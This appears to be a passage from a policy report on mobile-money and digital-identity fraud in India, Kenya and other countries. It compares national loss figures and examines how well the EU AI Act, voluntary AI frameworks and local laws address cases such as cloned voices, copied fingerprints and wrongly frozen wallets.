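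The timing does not clearly point to AI either. India's reported losses tripled in 2024, then levelled off in 2025 even though AI tools were better and cheaper. But India was also blocking SIM cards and WhatsApp accounts in large numbers, and losses might have kept rising without that.

Most of the documented thefts in Kenya and India relied on stolen data, bribed staff, rented accounts and human callers. Identity-check companies report rapid growth in deepfakes, but from a low base. On this evidence, AI probably added a small share of the losses up to 2025, though nobody can measure that share reliably. The rise in automated hacking since September 2026 is too recent to appear in these annual totals.

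### Whether leapfrogging economies lose more

The table compares reported losses in five countries. The American total comes from the FBI, as summarised by the security news site ThreatCluster. The British figure comes from the banks' association, UK Finance, and the Brazilian figure from data the central bank released to the press. All figures per person and as a share of GDP are approximate.

| Country and year | What the series counts | Loss per person | Share of GDP |
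|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Cybercrime that victims reported to the FBI | $61 | 0.07% |
| India, 2025 | Cyber fraud that citizens reported to the national portal | $1.80 | 0.07% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Card and account fraud that banks recorded, including payments the victim authorised | $22 | 0.04% |
| Brazil, 2024 | Pix payments disputed as fraud that banks did not return | $4.30 | 0.04% |
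| Kenya, 2025–26 | Bank fraud, plus mobile money fraud at its 2026 rate | $0.40 | 0.02% |

Americans lost far more money per person than Indians or Kenyans, but relative to GDP, India's reported losses were about the same as those of the United States and Kenya's were much smaller. The FBI's total includes some crimes against companies, the Brazilian series covers a single payment system, and the British series leaves out fraud that never reached a bank. These differences in coverage are large enough to change the order of the countries, so the table cannot show that any of them is safer than another. However, the reported totals do not support the claim that leapfrogging economies lose more.

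Losses as a share of payments show the same pattern. Kenya's mobile money fraud took about one shilling in every 35,000 that moved through M-Pesa. India's finance ministry counted 10.87 billion rupees of UPI fraud in the year to March 2024, or about one rupee in 18,000. In Britain, scams that persuaded customers to pay took about one pound for every 9,000 sent by instant transfer in 2024. In Brazil, the unreturned Pix money was about one real in 5,400. The American total was about one dollar in 6,000 of the $128 trillion in card, cheque and bank-to-bank payments counted by the Federal Reserve in 2021.

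However, India's figure depends heavily on who counts the fraud. If the 229 billion rupees that citizens reported in 2025 had all moved through UPI, fraud would have taken one in every 1,300 rupees sent through the system. Refund rules also affect the comparison. British victims report fraud because their banks will probably repay them, whereas M-Pesa customers who typed their own PIN can expect nothing. Better protection therefore raises the measured rate of fraud, and Kenya's rate may be very low partly because victims there have little to gain by reporting it.

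People can be more exposed to fraud in several ways that a national total does not separate. One is the chance of losing anything, and another is the size of a loss relative to income. Multiplied together, they give the share of GDP in the table:

**losses ÷ GDP = (cases ÷ people) × (average loss ÷ GDP per person)**

India recorded about one fraud report for every 520 people in 2025, and the average loss was about a third of GDP per person. The FBI receives about 3,000 complaints a day, or one a year for every 310 Americans, and the average loss was about a fifth of GDP per person. Indians were less likely to report a fraud, but those who did had lost more on average relative to GDP per person. British banks recorded about one case for every 21 people, mostly card fraud, and the average loss was under 1 per cent of GDP per person.

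These averages mostly leave out poor victims, who seldom report small losses. Ella Baby lost 780 cedis in Ghana, about a week's average income there, while the average British loss was about three days' average income in Britain. Incomes also vary within a country, so a theft of 1,030 shillings, the average M-Pesa payment, is a little over one day's average income in Kenya but more than three days' earnings for someone who makes 300 shillings a day.

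Recovery differs more clearly. The British refund rate is 86 per cent, while the Indian recovery rate is under 7 per cent. At those rates, if a Briton and an Indian each lost a month's income, the Briton would be short by about four days' income and the Indian by about 28 days'.

The last difference is whether the victim has another account. An American with an emptied current account may still have a credit card, and British banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the next working day. The almost 190 million adults who have only a mobile money account may have to borrow cash until the money comes back, if it does. The claim that leapfrogging economies are more exposed is strongest on what happens after a theft and weakest on how often thefts occur. None of the five national series records whether the emptied account was the victim's only one.

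## Whether AI rules written in rich countries fit these conditions

Rules on AI could help by making it harder for criminals to use AI or by making banks, phone companies and identity authorities use their own AI more carefully. Restricting criminals' use of AI can prevent at most the losses that AI adds, which were probably a small share of total losses up to 2025. More careful use by institutions would also help people whom a scanner turns away or whose wallet the software freezes by mistake, and national loss figures do not include these people.

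The best-known AI rules come from rich countries. The European Union's AI Act is a law, while the others are voluntary: the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, including systems that use deceptive techniques to push people into decisions that cause them significant harm. "High-risk" systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security before companies may sell them. For chatbots and AI-made media, the main duty is to disclose that AI is involved, and most other uses face few or no duties. The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop a system and release it under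 their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work.

The disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Providers of software that generates images, audio, video or text must mark its output in a way that other software can detect, although systems already on the market in August had until 2 December. Deployers who publish a deepfake must also label it so that people can see or hear the label without special tools. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

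The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list fraud among the dangers that disclosure should reduce. They say a deepfake need not show a real person, as long as the person could plausibly exist. They exempt private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, but treat anyone who regularly makes money from an activity as a professional. A full-time scammer would therefore be a deployer with a legal duty to label the fake. A social media site that only hosts the fake has no such duty under the AI Act.

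*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the EU AI Act's high-risk uses in eight areas, including schools and border control. Two exclusions from the list directly concern mobile money and digital identity.

- **Biometric verification.** A system is not high-risk if its sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission gives the examples of logging in to a bank account and comparing a live fingerprint with the one on an identity card.
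- **Financial fraud detection.** Software that scores people's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that detects financial fraud is not. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidance, explains that this holds whenever fraud detection is the system's main purpose, and that anti-money-laundering software is usually outside the list too.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes software that flags suspicious claims for public benefits as high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a payment that someone needs. Under the fraud exclusion, software that freezes the bank account into which the benefit is paid is not high-risk, even though the claimant may be just as short of money.

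None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Systems on the market by the relevant date can remain exempt until their design changes significantly.

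Since August 2025, separate duties have applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The developers must document the model, give those companies the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A program that only copies voices is too narrow to count as a general-purpose model.

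### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

NIST's AI risk framework, published in January 2023, sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions. Under "govern", the organisation decides who is responsible. Under "map", it describes where it will use the system and whom the system could harm. Under "measure", it tests the system in conditions like those of actual use. Under "manage", it acts on the results, keeps monitoring, and gives people a way to appeal against the system's decisions or have staff override them. NIST sets no maximum error rate, and nobody checks whether an organisation follows the framework.

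Outside auditors can certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard also from 2023. A company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks, and assess the possible effects on individuals and society. It then chooses from a list of 38 controls, such as event logs and checks on suppliers, and justifies any it leaves out. The auditor checks that the company follows these procedures, so a company could be certified and still use a fraud model that flags 0.5 per cent of honest payments.

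Frontier safety frameworks cover only the most capable models. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use them to name the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the rate Indians reported losing money in 2025, their losses would take about 77 years to reach $200 billion.

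The same version dropped persuasion from the list of tracked abilities and left it to the company's other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but again only for harm on a severe scale. These documents are therefore not designed to cover ordinary scams. They are more relevant to break-ins at payment suppliers, because developers test and restrict their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

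### The argument that the rules do not fit

Critics usually make this argument in parts. Put together, it is that these frameworks protect people only if four conditions hold.

1. The harmful user is a firm that a regulator can find and fine.
2. The regulator has power over the company that developed the AI.
3. Victims have access to courts, and records that support their claims.
4. Victims have a second account or channel to use while they wait.

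Yilma and Mutung'u, who work on technology law in Britain and Kenya, give the fullest academic account of this problem in *AI regulation in Africa* (2026). They argue that laws designed for mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights "do not translate cleanly" to countries without them. They object to African governments copying the EU's approach without first studying what AI is doing in their own countries, not to the approach itself. They cite data protection as a warning, since many African countries have passed data protection laws but have no supervisory body, or one without the money to enforce them.

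Most people who steal from mobile money accounts do not operate as firms with compliance departments, so a duty to label deepfakes changes how advertising agencies behave but not how gangs do. However, some harm comes from large, licensed companies, such as a mobile money provider that freezes the wrong wallet or a bank that rejects a worn fingerprint. These companies are the easiest to regulate, yet the AI Act leaves these uses of AI off its high-risk list. This omission is a stronger criticism of the Act than the fact that criminals ignore rules, and it applies in Europe too.

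**Power over developers.** The EU can threaten to fine a foreign company a share of its worldwide turnover because few companies want to leave a market of about 450 million people. Kenya cannot credibly do the same. In *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, Sidney (2026) argues that African governments are not behind, since they already use data protection law, procurement rules and limits on automated decisions, but fears "governance without power". Ugwumba (2026) instead attributes weak rules to African strategies that organise everything around "development", which in Ugwumba's view lets the companies concerned help write the rules that govern them.

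India's size gives it more influence, which it used to get tens of thousands of WhatsApp accounts blocked over digital arrest scams. But even the EU has little power over an anonymous programmer who posts a free model online, so this condition isn't met anywhere for some of the tools scammers use.

Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* argues that rural women, informal workers and speakers of languages that AI handles badly are the most exposed to ungoverned AI and the least likely to invoke the protections promised to them. *AI Governance In South Asia* reports that more than 60 per cent of workers in each of the five countries it covers have informal or precarious work. Someone without a contract or payslips will struggle to prove in court how much a frozen wallet cost them.

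Under the EU's AI Act, people affected by a high-risk system can complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of a decision, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make compensation claims easier but withdrew it in 2025. Europeans who want compensation therefore rely on existing courts and consumer law.

None of the four frameworks requires a company to keep a frozen customer supplied with money. An afternoon's freeze is usually a nuisance in a country where people have several accounts, but it can leave someone whose only account is mobile money without food or stock to sell. When the European Commission considers adding a use to the EU AI Act's high-risk list, it must weigh whether people can realistically opt out and how easily an authority can reverse the harm. A Kenyan lawmaker who applied those tests to wallet freezes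 could reasonably classify them as high-risk, although the EU does not.

Not everyone accepts that the European model fits badly. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* describes India as looking to the EU's AI Act for inspiration on risk classes, human oversight and a central authority, while some civil society groups in South Africa worry about following Europe uncritically. Policy Circle's *EU’s AI Act shows the way; India must move to playbooks* argues that India has been too ready to see regulation as a threat to innovation. Indian officials have been less enthusiastic. S. Krishnan, India's top civil servant for information technology, said he would avoid a new AI law unless it was "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). He argued that India already has many laws, not that the European one would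 fail there.

### A cloned voice from a free model

Suppose a woman in Kisumu, in western Kenya, gets a call in her son's voice, asking for money for the hospital. She sends 5,000 shillings by M-Pesa. The caller cloned the voice on a laptop with a model that anyone can download.

The AI Act's duty to mark AI output comes closest to fitting this case, but it still does not fit. It covers open-source systems, but the Commission's guidelines exempt a model published on its own for others to build on. The provider of a finished app would have to mark its output if it offered the app in Europe. But a user with the source code can often delete the part that adds the mark, and phone-line compression may destroy a mark that remains. The woman's handset could not read the mark anyway. The caller would have to label the deepfake if the call went to Europe, but would not do so.

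NIST's framework or the ISO standard might lead a voice-cloning company to check consent, for example by making the speaker read out a random sentence. That would make cloning through the company's website harder, but it would not affect a free model published by someone with no company to certify. Developers' safety frameworks do not treat voice cloning as a severe risk, although a developer can still be cautious. In March 2024 OpenAI held back a program that copied a voice from 15 seconds of audio because of the risk of misuse, but other groups released free models that do much the same.

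The EU has a stronger rule for AI-generated intimate content. The 2026 amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers general tools as well as those built for the purpose, if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A similar rule for cloned voices would require providers to plan for fraud instead of relying on the fraudster to add a label, but it could not remove the copies of voice-cloning tools that people have already downloaded.

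### A copied fingerprint at a village terminal

In the AePS thefts, the scanner read a silicone copy of the customer's finger and UIDAI confirmed the match. The European list would exclude this check because it compares one finger with one person's record. UIDAI's search for duplicates at enrolment would probably fall outside the list too. The Act lists only remote identification, which works without the person's active involvement, and people who enrol present their fingers themselves.

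According to its recitals, the Act leaves out verification because verification probably has a minor effect on people's rights compared with scanning people without their involvement. That is a fair description of unlocking a phone but a poor one of the check that decides whether a family in Jharkhand gets its rations or a villager can withdraw the only cash they have.

If India had a law like the Act, but with such checks listed, UIDAI would have to design them to resist attacks and state how accurate they were. Such a law might have brought in the liveness check sooner. It would not have protected the thumbprints that registries had put online, which is a matter for data protection law. The older software, which compared lists of ridge points, may also have been too simple to count as AI.

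NIST's advice to test a system in realistic conditions would have helped, because such a test would include thieves with copied fingerprints and labourers with worn ones. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have looked for a testing procedure but would not necessarily have tried a rubber copy of a fingerprint on the scanner. A narrower standard, ISO/IEC 30107, would have helped more. It defines how to measure the share of copies that a sensor accepts and the share of living fingers that it wrongly rejects. Neither figure is in the Indian government's replies on the subject. Developers' safety frameworks are not relevant to this case.

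### A SIM card for a person who does not exist

The marking duty could do some good when a fraudster opens a phone line in the name of an invented person, with a generated portrait, and uses the line to collect stolen money. An invented but realistic face counts as a deepfake under the Commission's guidelines, and so does a realistic picture of an object, which would include an identity card. A phone company could immediately reject a marked picture.

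Suppose one applicant in 50 sends a generated portrait and 60 per cent of those portraits carry a mark. The company would catch the marked ones, and the share of generated portraits among the remaining applications would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. The benefit would shrink as forgers switched to tools that leave no mark or learned to remove it. Marks would probably stop careless forgers for longer than organised ones.

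The phone company's face-matching software would not count as high-risk under Europe's rules, since it only verifies identity. Under NIST's framework or the ISO standard, a careful company would test the software on its own customers' faces, since some programs make far more errors on African faces. But neither would stop a dishonest agent from registering lines in other people's names. No frontier safety framework applies. The Fuliza suspects allegedly relied on access to identity records, so AI rules would have made little difference in that case.

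### A wallet that software freezes by mistake

Of the four cases, an AI law should work best when a provider's software mistakes a savings group treasurer's wallet for a mule account and freezes it. Nobody has committed a crime, the provider has a licence and an address, and the software is part of its business.

The AI Act would not class the software as high-risk because its purpose is to detect fraud. If the same provider used AI to decide whether the treasurer could have an overdraft, that system would be high-risk. A treasurer in Europe would have to rely mainly on payment law and on data protection law, which gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions.

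If a country copied the Act but removed the exemption, the provider would have to test its software, keep logs and let trained staff oversee it. Oversight is only useful if there are few enough alerts for staff to examine, so the provider would also need pressure to reduce false alarms. Otherwise staff would end up approving the software's decisions without looking at them.

NIST's framework fits this case well, because it asks organisations to let people appeal and to test the system on the kinds of customers it will affect. ISO/IEC 42001 would require the provider to assess how a freeze affects an individual. Either could have helped the treasurer, but only if the provider had chosen to follow it and had taken its poorest customers into account. *Mind the Gap* adds that NIST's framework depends on auditors, technical reviewers and good local data, which many institutions in poorer countries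 lack. A big operator like Safaricom could probably afford them, but a rural cooperative could not.

The table also lists the rules outside AI law that bear on each case.

| Case | EU AI Act | NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 | Developers' safety frameworks | More direct rule outside AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Marks and labels, which the caller can avoid | Consent checks, if a voice company chooses them | Nothing | A delay on first payments to a new recipient |
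| Copied fingerprint | Nothing, as verification is excluded | Realistic testing, if the operator chooses it | Nothing | Masked registry documents and measured liveness checks |
| SIM for an invented person | Marks could expose careless forgers | Testing on local faces | Nothing | Limits on lines per person and supervision of agents |
| Wrongly frozen wallet | Nothing, as fraud detection is excluded | Appeals and an impact assessment | Nothing | Deadlines for the provider and access to money for essentials |

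### What defenders of the frameworks reply

One objection is that AI rules were not written to stop payment fraud, which payment and telecoms law handles everywhere. This is largely right, and the last column of the table supports it. Britain's refund rules come from its payments regulator, and India's new procedure for holding suspect money comes from its central bank. Pursuit similarly recommends that governments concentrate on two or three sectors instead of the whole economy, and finance would be a sensible choice. It also recommends a single well-funded regulator, shared government data and training for officials.

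The European Commission itself, however, gives fraud as a reason for the disclosure duties, so it is fair to ask whether they reduce fraud. If governments leave AI in payments to payment regulators, those regulators have to cover what the AI Act leaves out, including false alarms.

The case for self-regulation by developers is stronger than the table suggests, because developers also ban abusive accounts. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had closed accounts belonging to scam networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. These bans protect people in Ghana as much as people in Germany, whether or not Ghana has an AI regulator. But they work only for models that developers run on their own computers, and a banned gang can open another account, buy illegally resold access or download an open model. Developers also choose which abuse to look for and what to publish,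 so an African regulator cannot easily tell how well they detect scams in Hausa or Swahili.

Common standards could also save small regulators a lot of work. A central bank with a handful of technical staff could require a certificate or accept a European assessment instead of inspecting every fraud model itself. Companies would not have to satisfy 54 African rulebooks. However, the Act does not require a high-risk assessment for biometric verification or fraud detection, so regulators will have no such European assessment to borrow for those systems. Where assessments do exist, they may not cover local conditions. TechCabal's *Why Africa cannot afford to import its AI governance frameworks* gives the example of a credit-scoring model validated in Britain, which would contain different assumptions about financial behaviour from one built for Lagos or Accra.

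Compliance also costs money, and Vellum's *The AI Scramble*, a Kenyan commentary, warns that audits and documentation could shut African firms out. That would favour the largest foreign suppliers and could deepen dependence on a few shared systems. The EU's delay also weakens the case for borrowing its rules. ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* observes that the delay raised doubts about the Act's practicality, and so about its value to African partners. If the EU could not get its standards and authorities ready in two years, poorer countries that copy the Act should expect to need longer.

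Rich countries have the same gap in protection against scams. The marking duty helps a mother in Lyon who sends money to a cloned voice no more than it helps one in Kisumu, and a French bank's fraud software is not classed as high-risk, just as Safaricom's would not be. The conditions about harmful users and distant developers are therefore not met in Europe either, so the problem is a general weakness of AI law rather than a poor fit with Africa or South Asia.

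The two settings do differ on the conditions about courts and second accounts. The AI Act adds to older European laws that make banks refund most unauthorised payments, let people contest some automated decisions and give legal residents a right to a basic bank account. Those laws are one reason the Act's exemption for fraud software does relatively little damage in Europe. If a country copied the exemption without them, the savings group's treasurer could complain only to the company that froze the wallet.

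## Rules made in India, Kenya and the African Union

India, Kenya and the African Union have written their own AI policies instead of copying the European Union's AI Act. Nearly all of these policies are voluntary. The binding rules that most affect payments and identity come from central banks, data protection laws and criminal laws, which apply whether or not anyone used AI. Kenya's cybercrime law is the most contested of these because it punishes computer fraud but has also exposed journalists and bloggers to prison.

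| Measure | Legal force | Body in charge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's AI Governance Guidelines (2025) | Voluntary | Electronics ministry | No penalty for ignoring them |
| Report on AI by a Reserve Bank of India committee (2025) | Recommendations | Reserve Bank | Binding rules on refunds and account holds came separately |
| Kenya's AI strategy (2025) | Government policy | ICT ministry | No dedicated money in the 2026/27 budget |
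| Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act (2018, amended 2025) | Criminal law | Police, prosecutors and a coordination committee | In use, without the parts that courts struck down |
| African Union's Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Policy | African Union Commission | Guides national strategies |
| Malabo Convention (2014) | Treaty, binding on countries that ratify it | National authorities | In force since June 2023 |
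| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) | Treaty, binding once 40 countries ratify it | UN Office on Drugs and Crime | Open for signature until 31 December |
| UN safeguards for digital public infrastructure (2024) | Voluntary | UN technology office and UN Development Programme | Countries choose whether to use them |

### India's voluntary guidelines

India's electronics ministry, MeitY, launched its *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025 after receiving more than 2,500 submissions on an earlier draft, according to Mondaq. The guidelines cover every industry and combine voluntary measures with a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into shared digital systems. The ministry prefers to adapt existing liability laws rather than write a new one.

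According to the law firm JSA, the ministry wants companies to publish transparency reports, offer complaint channels in several languages, and consider auditing their algorithms. A complaint channel in Kannada or Bhojpuri would help someone whose account the bank's software has frozen. But the ministry's guidelines include no penalty for banks that ignore them. Companies may also give sensitive reports to regulators in confidence, so the public might not learn how often the software is wrong.

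A rule built into a shared system does not have to be enforced company by company. If India's payments corporation added a delay to first payments to new recipients, every bank and app on UPI would have to follow it. The drawback is that the body that runs the system also judges how well it works. UIDAI designs and operates the Aadhaar fingerprint check, and the government gave no error rates in its replies to parliament about the liveness check.

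India's data protection law may not cover the thumbprints on published property deeds, one of the main sources of stolen fingerprints. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whose main duties are due to start in 2027, exempts personal data that someone is legally required to make public. A state that is required to publish deeds could argue that this exemption covers the thumbprints on them.

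India's government has been stricter about deepfakes. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to label realistic AI-made images, audio and video, and large platforms must ask users whether their posts contain any. India's rule puts the duty to label on platforms, which the government can find, whereas Europe's AI Act leaves it to the scammer. The rule suits fake adverts like those aimed at Fuliza users in Kenya, but it doesn't cover cloned voices on ordinary phone calls.

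The most relevant Indian document for banks is an August 2025 report by a Reserve Bank committee. It recommends that each bank's board approve an AI policy, that banks report AI failures, and that customers know when they are dealing with AI and can contest its decisions. Banks would remain liable for customers' losses, but supervisors would be lenient about a first failure if the bank had taken proper precautions. This is a reasonable compromise, since banks that fear punishment for every error may hide their errors. It works only if supervisors find out about them, and the recommendations are not binding by themselves.

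The committee also found that only about a fifth of the 612 institutions it surveyed were using or developing AI. A rural cooperative without a fraud model does not have to explain a model's false alarms, but it may miss mule accounts that a larger bank would catch.

### Kenya's AI strategy and the bill that may follow

Kenya launched its 2025–2030 AI strategy in March 2025. The strategy's priorities include infrastructure, data, research, talent, governance, investment and ethics, according to OECD's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026). Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI but who will call the shots* reports that the strategy is estimated to cost 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years, but that the 2026/27 budget allocates no money specifically to it. In December 2025, the government released a plan for implementing the strategy, according to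 Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*.

*The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a new cabinet committee, draft policies on AI and data, and an Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026. The bill would create an AI Commissioner who, according to EY (2026), would oversee enforcement of the Data Protection Act, which already has its own commissioner. If that is correct, a customer with a complaint about an automated decision could face two offices with the same job.

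Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 requires a company that makes a significant decision by software alone to tell the person affected, who can then ask the company to reconsider. The savings group treasurer whose wallet a provider freezes by mistake could use this right in Kenya today. But because the rule covers only decisions made by software alone, a provider could argue that it does not apply if a clerk approved the freeze, even without checking it.

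### The SIM-swap offence that Parliament removed

The official text of Kenya's October 2025 law, Kenya Gazette's *The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), does not include the offence of unauthorised SIM swaps that was in the bill. Press reports such as allAfrica's *Kenya's Revised Computer Misuse and Cybercrime Act* mistakenly list it among the new crimes. Mwanaspoti's *Security or surveillance?* went to press before the government published the signed version, which may explain how the error spread.

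A clause in a Kenyan cybercrime bill would have punished anyone who took over another person's SIM card with intent to commit an offence. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Report on the Consideration of the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Bill* (2025) records objections to it. The ICT ministry asked a parliamentary committee to delete the clause because telecoms law already covered SIM cards. KICTANet, a Kenyan digital policy group, expected prosecutors to struggle to prove intent and police to lack the forensic skills to trace a swap. It suggested requiring more than one proof of identity for every SIM replacement. ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa, a free-expression group, objected in its *Memorandum on the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2025) that "an offence" could mean any offence, however minor. It also opposed prison sentences for SIM swaps.

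The deletion probably made little difference to the punishment a thief could face. The table draws on *Investigation And Prosecution Of Offences Under The Computer Misuse And Cybercrimes Act* (ODPP, 2026), a guide that Kenya's prosecution service published in September. Courts can impose the fine, the prison term or both. The last column lists likely uses, which the courts might not accept.

| Offence | Maximum fine (shillings) | Maximum prison term | Likely use |
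|---|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | 20 million | 10 years | Emptying a wallet after a SIM swap |
| Computer forgery for gain | 20 million | 10 years | Submitting a generated identity card |
| Cyber harassment | 20 million | 10 years | Threatening or grossly offensive messages |
| Phishing | 300,000 | 3 years | Ringing a customer to get a PIN |
| Identity theft | 200,000 | 3 years | Using somebody else's password |
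| Withholding a payment received in error | 200,000 | 2 years | Hiding a mistaken transfer |
| SIM swap (deleted from the bill) | 200,000 | 2 years | Taking over a phone number |

The deleted offence would still have let police act against someone who had taken over phone numbers but not yet stolen any money. The amended Act's definition of identity theft now includes using another person's SIM card, which may help prosecutors in such a case, but the wording of the offence itself has not changed.

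Kenya's phishing offence now covers emails and phone calls, which is the most useful change for mobile money users, but the caller must be seeking personal information or access to a computer system. The wrong-transfer caller in Ghana wanted only money, so a Kenyan prosecutor would probably have to charge a similar caller with obtaining money by false pretences. The offence of withholding a mistaken payment could help such scammers, because they can truthfully tell a victim that hiding somebody else's money is a crime. Asking the provider to reverse the payment protects the victim from both the scam and prosecution.

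For many of these offences, the guide tells prosecutors to ask the court to make a convicted thief compensate the victim. Few victims are likely to benefit, because many cases never reach court. Safaricom, for example, reports only a small share of its staff fraud cases to the police.

### Blocked websites and punished speech

The 2025 amendment also let the National Computer and Cybercrimes Co-ordination Committee order websites and apps blocked if it considered them proven to promote "unlawful activities". The committee's duties include advising the government on mobile money security. According to Kenya Law's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act* (2018), its members include the heads of the army, police and intelligence service, or their representatives, and the central bank governor. Parliament heard a proposal to add the Data Commissioner and the head of the national human rights commission,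 but did not adopt it.

Digital Policy Alert's *High Court ruled Section 6(1)(ja) and Section 27(1)(b)* lists six petitions against the amendment, which the High Court heard together. On 2 July 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaundi struck down the blocking power because it let officials decide what was unlawful without a judge. She also struck down a provision punishing communication "likely" to cause suicide, which she found too vague for a criminal law. This account of the ruling comes from ARTICLE 19 Eastern Africa's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya's Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026), a statement from some of the winning side.

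The ICT ministry had raised both problems with the parliamentary committee. It said that people are unlikely to know beforehand that their words will lead someone to suicide, and it asked the committee to delete the blocking power or balance it against human rights. Parliament passed both provisions anyway.

A longer case concerned the original Act of 2018. Bloggers had challenged 26 of its provisions, and on 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down the sections on false information while upholding others. The judges described those sections as "akin to unguided missiles", according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law* (2026). In *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE)* (2026), decided on 17 July, the Supreme Court of Kenya gave the Speaker more time to appeal but did not rule on the sections.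 Prosecutors, who had already filed their own appeal, argued that the Court of Appeal's judgment had left a legal vacuum.

Critics also object to how the authorities have used the law. CPJ's *Kenya court due to rule on cybercrimes law* (2026) describes Peter Maseke Mwita, a journalist in Mombasa who faced up to ten years in prison over a WhatsApp message sent by mistake. A residents' association told Parliament that the authorities had used the law against critics of the government. Under the Act, a harassing message can bring a fine 100 times the maximum for identity theft, and the association asked for much lower fines.

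The ICT minister, William Kabogo, replied that the law does not criminalise criticism, satire or legitimate journalism, according to The Star's *Inside Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act* (2025). He named SIM-swap fraud and deepfakes among the threats that justified it. Court rulings support the critics on the provisions that judges struck down. Computer fraud, phishing and identity theft remained offences without those provisions, so police did not need the power to punish speech to pursue thieves.

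Without the blocking power, officials can't act as quickly against fraud. A fake loan site can collect PINs and move to a new address within a day, and a court order takes longer. The July judgment left in place a section that lets officials ask a court to remove content or close a site. Parliament could also allow a block of two or three days that lapses unless a judge confirms it, like a short hold on suspect money.

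Some proposals would widen surveillance more directly. The ICT ministry wanted service providers to keep every user's internet addresses and activity logs for at least three months to help investigators. Parliament left this out of the amendment. Investigators could probably investigate most account-takeover cases using records of SIM replacements and wallet logins, without a log of everyone's online activity.

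India had a similar argument in late 2025, when the telecoms department ordered phone makers to install a government anti-fraud app on new handsets. The app lets users check for SIM cards registered in their names. Critics feared that the state could use it for surveillance, and the government withdrew the order within days. It maintained that the app was meant to protect customers and that they could delete it. The app is useful, and people can install it voluntarily.

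### African and UN agreements

African Union leaders adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed. Kenya was not among those 15 countries. The treaty requires members to make computer fraud a crime and to set up a data protection authority.

Two provisions of the African Union's Malabo Convention apply to uses of AI that the EU's AI Act leaves off its high-risk list. An organisation that processes biometrics or national identity numbers generally needs permission from the data protection authority. People also have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based only on automated evaluation of their personal characteristics. These provisions cover fingerprint checks and some automated account freezes, but each country has to pass its own law and fund its authority to put them into effect, and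 many have not.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 has no legal force, so it puts no duties on banks or phone companies. It encourages governments to write national strategies, train people and build up data in African languages, which could make fraud detection in Hausa or Swahili more reliable.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, aims to speed up cross-border investigations. Members would have to criminalise online theft and fraud, help each other preserve and share electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night. Countries that have only signed the treaty do not yet have these duties. INTERPOL counted 21 African signatories, compared with 13 African countries that had ratified the older Budapest Convention, a European treaty open to other countries.

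Human rights groups object that the UN convention reaches far beyond cybercrime. Governments can request electronic evidence about any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Kenya's cyber harassment offence, which carries up to ten years, would be covered. Its phishing offence, with a three-year maximum, would be covered only if it matched one of the convention's own offences. Supporters point out that a country can refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish somebody for their political opinions, though this protects people only if the country holding the evidence is willing to refuse.

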